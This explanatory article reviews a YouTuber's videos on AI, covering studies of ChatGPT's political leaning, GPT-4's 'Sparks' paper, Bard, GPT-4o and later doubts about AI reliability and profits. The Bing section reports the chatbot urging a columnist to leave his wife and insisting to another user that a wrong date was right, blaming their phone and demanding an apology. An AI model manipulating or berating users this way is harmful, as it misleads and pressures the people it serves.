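The researchers also gave ChatGPT pairs of opposite statements, each in a new chat, and told it to answer only "Support" or "Not support" based on facts. They presented each statement three times. ChatGPT consistently took the left-leaning side on abortion, gun control, taxes on high incomes and some other issues. But it answered "Not support" both when the statement said a universal basic income would be good policy and when it said it would be bad policy. A screenshot of either answer alone would suggest a political leaning, right-wing for the first and left-wing for the second, but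 together the answers express no coherent position.

### Rozado's tests and later measurements

As a broader measure of bias, the video cites four political quizzes, all of which put ChatGPT on the left. The quizzes match those that David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT in December 2022 and described in *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (2022).

One of them, the Political Compass Test, asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with a series of statements. It then places them on two scales from −10 to 10, one from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022) lists ChatGPT as opposing the death penalty and supporting abortion rights, immigration and higher taxes on the rich, among other positions. Altraide describes the result as left-leaning and slightly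 libertarian.

After a second round of tests in December, Rozado tentatively thought that OpenAI had corrected the bias, but a January round again placed ChatGPT on the left, according to The Decoder. Rozado (2023) then reported the results of 15 tests, one of them in Spanish. Fourteen of the tests found a preference for left-leaning views.

Fifteen tests are much better evidence than a few screenshots, but they share the weakness of making the chatbot choose from fixed answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a review of such studies, lists no robustness checks for Rozado's Political Compass result, which was around −5 on both scales. Hartmann and colleagues varied the order, formality and language of the questions and still placed ChatGPT at about −7 on the economic scale and −5 on the social one. One choice of wording is therefore less likely to have produced the result.

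However, people rarely ask chatbots to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection to a 2023 paper by Motoki and colleagues, which aimed to compare ChatGPT's normal answers with its answers when impersonating partisans. Narayanan and Kapoor found that open questions were much more likely to produce neutral answers, as Willison reports in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* They also objected that the researchers had tested an older GPT-3 model instead of ChatGPT.

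Newer studies partly address the objection by analysing what models write as well as how they answer quizzes. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews several. In one, text written by language models resembled the language of Democratic members of Congress more than that of Republicans. In another, users rated models' answers and perceived a leftward slant across various models, but they preferred neutral answers.

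Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combines four methods. For one, he gave each model three political tests, ten times each, and averaged the results. Chatbots scored left of centre on both economic and social questions, while base models, which have not yet had human feedback training, scored close to the centre. With the other three methods, he found a very mild left-leaning bias in base models too. He suggests that base models' often incoherent answers may have blurred their test results.

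The claim that many chatbots lean left seems well supported, but how far they lean is less certain. Users can't predict from a quiz score how slanted the answer to an ordinary question will be.

### Causes and remedies

Altraide offers two explanations for the bias. ChatGPT learned from news media, universities and social media companies, which he says lean left, and the people who rated its answers may have added their own views. The summary calls these raters OpenAI researchers, but OpenAI mainly used hired contractors for InstructGPT, an earlier model. Rozado's 2025 results suggest that both explanations are partly right and that more of the bias arises after the initial training. He had also shown that further training can easily shift a model's political leaning. He used $300 of computing to make RightWingGPT, which consistently gave right-leaning answers, according to the Manhattan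 Institute.

Altraide also suspects a commercial motive, since left-leaning answers suit the public image of large American companies. OpenAI had denied any such intention four days before his video. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it published part of its instructions to reviewers, which told them not to favour any political group, and called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". But reviewers can follow neutral instructions and still prefer answers that match their own views. Sam Altman later said, in a podcast that Brookings quotes, "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters."

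OpenAI promised more neutral default answers, more public input and a version of ChatGPT that users could adjust to their own values. It acknowledged that too much adjustment could produce chatbots that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Such chatbots could add more to the problem that worried Altraide than a shared bias would, because each user would see even less of the other side.

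He suggests letting independent reviewers examine the training data and methods, and choosing the data more carefully, which he admits is easier said than done. Better data would do little about bias that comes from human ratings, so reviewing the training methods looks more useful. OpenAI has since published the Model Spec, a framework of intended rules for its models' behavior, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Outsiders can compare an answer with these rules, but they can't learn from them how the model produced it.

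### Bing's hostile conversations

The video then covers the new Bing's strange behaviour. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to the chatbot for two hours on 14 February. It said it loved him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Roose said the conversation left him "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*).

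Roose admitted that he had tried to push the chatbot out of its comfort zone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the more a user steers the chatbot down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. This fits how language models work, since each emotional or hostile reply becomes part of the text the model continues and makes another such reply more likely. Microsoft considered limiting conversation length, which would keep such replies from building up.

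But some users got hostile answers without trying to provoke them. One asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet, because 12 February 2023 came before 16 December 2022. When the user objected, it suggested that their phone was faulty, told them "You are wasting my time and yours" and asked for an apology, as Pringle (2023) reports in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*. In TechRadar's example, Bing insisted that "sweetheart" has eight letters, and left out two letters when it showed its count.

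Altraide compares Bing with Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls persuaded to make offensive statements. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day. The *Avatar* conversation is arguably more worrying for a search engine than Tay or Roose's experiment, because it began with an ordinary search. A few genuine conversations are enough to show that Bing could become hostile to its users, but not how often it did.

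## GPT-4 and its rivals, from March 2023 on

Five weeks after his video on Bing and political bias, Altraide returned to AI with *AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think*. Its official description on TheTVDB presents it as a look at "the two weeks that changed the world" and mentions GPT-4, Google's Bard, the image generator Midjourney v5 and "talk of AGI from Microsoft". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. This account is based on that description, which doesn't indicate which risks Altraide raised or whether he agreed with Microsoft.

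### Two weeks in March

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company reported in its paper that the model passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers" (quoted in AALS's *A look at ChatGPT's performance on the bar exam*). Martinez later disputed this ranking.

Midjourney released version 5 the day after GPT-4. It produced more realistic images and much better hands, according to Fstoppers' *AI's Incredible Advancements Just in the Last Week*. Misshapen hands had been one of the easiest ways to recognise an AI picture, so the improvement made fakes harder to spot. Judging by the credits copied in AIPressRoom's *AI is Evolving Quicker Than You Suppose [GPT-4 and beyond]*, Altraide gave Midjourney its own section and showed a clip made with Runway, a video generator.

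Google opened Bard to users in the US and UK on 21 March. A reviewer quoted in Notre Dame's *The AI Check In* found that ChatGPT was best with words, Bing was best at finding information, and Bard was "doing its best". Two days after Bard opened, OpenAI announced plugins that would let ChatGPT search the web, according to *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2023). In December, Altraide had listed the lack of web access among ChatGPT's weaknesses.

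### The "Sparks" paper

Microsoft's talk of AGI came from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper of about 155 pages by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. They wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. According to lifearchitect, the original title was *First Contact With an AGI System*. As OpenAI's largest backer, Microsoft had a financial interest in the claim.

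Bubeck and colleagues argued largely from individual tasks they had picked themselves. In one, they asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested spreading the eggs over the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top, with the screen facing down and the keyboard facing up, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. The wording is odd for a closed laptop, but the idea is sensible, since nine eggs in a grid make a fairly level base, unlike a single egg. The researchers saw the grid as a sign of common sense, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning*.

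Bubeck himself was convinced when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn, which a model that only produces text has to do by writing drawing code. In the Microsoft interview *AI Frontiers*, he says that earlier systems didn't really get the concept of a cat or a dog, but that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn". The drawing is better evidence than a fluent description, which the model could piece together from existing text, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 understands what it drew. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought it uncertain whether text from systems like GPT-4 reflected human-like logic and understanding, according to OnMSFT.

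Hand-picked examples show what a model can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. If a model solves only one in five puzzles of a certain kind, a researcher who tries ten of them has an 89% chance of getting at least one correct answer. In print, that answer looks the same as one from a model that solves every puzzle. To measure the success rate, someone has to choose the puzzles in advance and count every answer.

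As the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out, the researchers also conceded in the paper that GPT-4 had not solved planning on complex tasks. This was probably because it couldn't go back and change a word, so it struggled when an early word depended on a later one. A person asked for a sentence that begins by stating its own word count would draft the sentence, count the words and fill in the number, but GPT-4 had to write the number first. Newer models can write the draft in their hidden reasoning.

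### What outsiders could not check

Marcus called the AGI claim "silly" and asked whether a calculator could also count as an early, incomplete AGI. The comparison is a little unfair, since a calculator does one thing and Microsoft based its case on the range of things GPT-4 could do. But he was right that the words "early" and "incomplete" make the claim very hard to refute.

His more serious objection was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training text, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had worked out an answer or had seen a similar one. Ernie Davis had pointed out to Marcus that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to the training data. If a researcher typed in a new puzzle in March and the next version solved it in June, that version might have been trained on that puzzle.

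Outsiders couldn't repeat Microsoft's tests either. Bubeck's team had used an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI adjusted it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. So a worse answer to the egg puzzle from the public version would prove little about the paper.

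Marcus went too far when he wrote that the claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". Outsiders could test whether the public GPT-4 seemed to reason by writing new puzzles and counting how many it solved, though they could not test whether Microsoft's examples were typical of the early version.

*GPT-4: We Are in a Major Technological Change* (2023) recommended the paper as required reading and praised its thoughtful treatment of the model's flaws. Andrea Martin, who studies language and computation at the Max Planck Society, told The Register (2023) that AGI was a "red herring". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, saw "some interesting phenomena" in the paper but also "some really over-the-top claims", according to Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Ringer worried that calling a system highly intelligent encourages people to trust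 it even when it is deeply flawed. That worry applies however AGI is defined, and it is close to Altraide's advice about important factual questions.

### Google's reply, May 2023

*Google Strikes Back* covers Google's developer conference, Google I/O. Altraide thought the first Bard was poor and rushed, but Google's new products impressed him, according to TwinMind's machine-written summary. Bard was now better at maths and logic. It also had live internet access, which ChatGPT did not yet offer the general public, and people in 180 countries could use it without a waiting list. Altraide also thought Microsoft had failed to make use of Bing's early lead.

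In Google's search demonstration, a user asked whether Bryce Canyon or Arches National Park would be better for a family with children and a dog. The system answered that both suited children but Bryce Canyon was better for pets, and it gave supporting links. In Gmail, a short instruction could produce a complete email that drew on earlier messages. The video raises the possibility of AI systems writing to each other, with people less and less involved in business correspondence.

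Two of the video's most impressive numbers need explanation. Med-PaLM 2, a medical version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, reportedly gave nine times fewer wrong answers than the standard PaLM. That could be a fall from 45% to 5% or from 9% to 1%, and a doctor would treat those two systems quite differently. The video also credits AlphaFold, Google's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with 400 million years of progress in weeks. It had predicted about 200 million shapes, so the figure seems to be based on two years of laboratory work for each. But scientists would never have studied most of those proteins in a laboratory.

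TwinMind's summary does not mention hallucination by name, but it comes closest when it lists easy fact-checking and several drafts of each answer among Bard's advantages. Comparing drafts can show when the model is probably guessing, such as when they give different dates for the same event, but drafts that agree may all repeat the same falsehood from the training text.

Altraide approved of Google's plan to label AI-made images with watermarks and metadata (information stored in the image file). One viewer objected in a comment that people can remove the metadata or take a screenshot. The objection is sound for metadata, but a watermark in the picture itself may survive a screenshot.

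Another viewer feared that letting AI sift information would "seriously hinder critical thinking skills". Altraide does not raise this worry in TwinMind's summary. His main reservation was about speed, since competition from Microsoft and OpenAI had made Google give up its earlier caution. He expected the full effect to take years to judge.

### A chatbot with a voice, May 2024

A year later, Altraide's account covered both hallucination and critical thinking. *ChatGPT Can Now Talk Like a Human* is about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text, sound and images. It answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, according to Summify's *ChatGPT Can Now Talk Like a Human [Latest Updates]*, the machine-written summary used here. Many earlier voice assistants turned speech into text, wrote a reply and read it aloud, which took longer and lost the speaker's tone. GPT-4o could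 respond to tone and sound emotional.

In the video, Altraide presents this as a large step towards natural conversation. He suggests the model could describe surroundings to blind people, patiently tutor students and keep lonely people company. He also questions whether anyone would still need separate AI assistant devices, such as the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin, when a phone could do the same job.

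Hallucination is also most troublesome in tutoring, because a student can't easily recognise a wrong explanation, and the video warns about using AI in education without close supervision. Speech may make this worse, since a listener can't reread a sentence or click on a source. Replying quickly also limits how much a model can reason. At the 100 to 150 tokens per second that Erdil gives for GPT-4o, a model could write only about 30 to 50 tokens in 320 milliseconds, far too few for the long hidden reasoning that newer models use on difficult questions.

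A student who has AI write a homework essay loses the practice in critical thinking that the essay was meant to provide, even if every sentence is correct. More accurate models would reduce the first problem but not this one, and might make students more tempted to hand over the work.

Emotional reliance is the third concern. Summify presents companionship as a possible remedy for loneliness that people might also come to depend on too much. A warm voice and a quick reply produce both effects. In 2024 this was a reasonable concern rather than a finding, since the summary gives no evidence of how many people had become dependent.

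### Why the titles are a poor guide

Altraide's later titles sound increasingly hostile to AI, but the same video can appear under different titles. TheTVDB's *Season 2025* (2025) lists the video from 28 April 2025 under a statement, *AI is Making You Dumber. Here's Why*, while Summify's list of the channel's videos has it under a question, *Is AI Making Us Dumber?*

*Are We All Wrong About AI?*, from September 2024, is largely favourable to AI despite its sceptical title. Altraide hoped it would make viewers less negative about AI, according to Recall's *Are We All Wrong About AI?* (2024). Recall's summary is machine-written and calls him "Toogo", so its details may be unreliable. It describes Nvidia software that speeds up part of chip production by up to 40 times, and AI that finds surviving kelp forests in satellite images. It also says that Microsoft and an American national laboratory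 used AI to search millions of candidate battery materials, and built a battery that needed 70% less lithium than current designs.

Few of these examples involve a chatbot, and people can check the results by measuring the battery in a laboratory or diving to look for the kelp. Altraide could therefore praise these uses without taking back his warnings about chatbots.

### Later doubts about reliability

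In September 2025 he released *Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong*. The description in TheTVDB's entry of the same name (2025) is milder than the title. It says that AI had disrupted some jobs and that companies that rushed to adopt it had come to regret it. *Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI* presents the same video under another name and links to its sources, including reports about Taco Bell rethinking voice AI at its drive-throughs and a bank that rehired workers after the chatbot replacing them did the job badly. Eight of the 20 different links lead to the Telegraph newspaper, and several others lead to social media. The links show what kind of evidence Altraide gathered, but not how he weighed it.

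A later video, Summify's *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)*, is based on a more systematic source, the Remote Labor Index. For the index, researchers took 240 freelance projects that had paid about $630 on average, in fields such as video, design, game development and architecture. AI models received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether the AI's work was at least as good.

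| Model | Success rate | Equivalent out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 5% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Gemini | 1.25% | 3 |

Common failures included unusable files, unfinished work and poor quality. The study is much better evidence than the egg puzzle, because the researchers counted failures as well as successes. But "96% of jobs" is misleading, because the study tested individual projects, not whole occupations, and counted work as a failure even if a professional could have finished it in an hour. The two Claude models are only three projects apart, so their order is uncertain.

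The numbers also describe models that companies have since replaced. By late 2026, the best models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. e-Discovery Team's *Something Big Is Happening* criticizes AI hype but accepts that coding has advanced rapidly and that models can work alone for longer. It calls the progress "jagged", so a design studio can't judge from strong coding results whether it can hand over a project. Someone would need to repeat the freelance test with current models to find out.

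The video also cites Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who argues that current designs may be near their peak and that more data and computing power won't fix their basic limits. Altraide likewise calls for more foundational research. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus similarly considers the recurring faults of language models inherent to the technology.

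AI's results in mathematics count against the idea of a peak. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* discussed an AI solution to one of the Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI has solved more famous problems since. These results don't refute Marcus on reliability, because mathematicians can check proofs and discard the bad attempts.

### Later doubts about business

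Some of Altraide's later evidence concerns only whether AI is profitable. A model can work well and still lose money for the company that buys or builds it. His sources for *Replacing Humans* include coverage of an MIT report that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing. A pilot can fail because the model makes mistakes, because employees don't use it, or because the time it saves doesn't produce income. In *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs*, he cites a PwC finding that many chief executives saw no immediate return and a Gartner prediction that companies would reverse some layoffs.

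Another video is about AI data centres. Transcripted's *Why AI data centres are hitting a wall*, a machine-made recap, lists cancelled projects, strained financing, shortages of labour and electrical transformers, and local opposition to noise, water use and energy costs. The new centres had also created fewer jobs than people hoped. These problems don't imply that the models work badly, since a shortage of transformers can delay a data centre however good the software is, and strong demand for AI would make the shortage worse.

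The progress of 2026 therefore only partly resolves the doubts about the business. More capable models give customers more reason to pay, but competition pushes prices down. After an 80% price cut like OpenAI's in July, a company needs to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.
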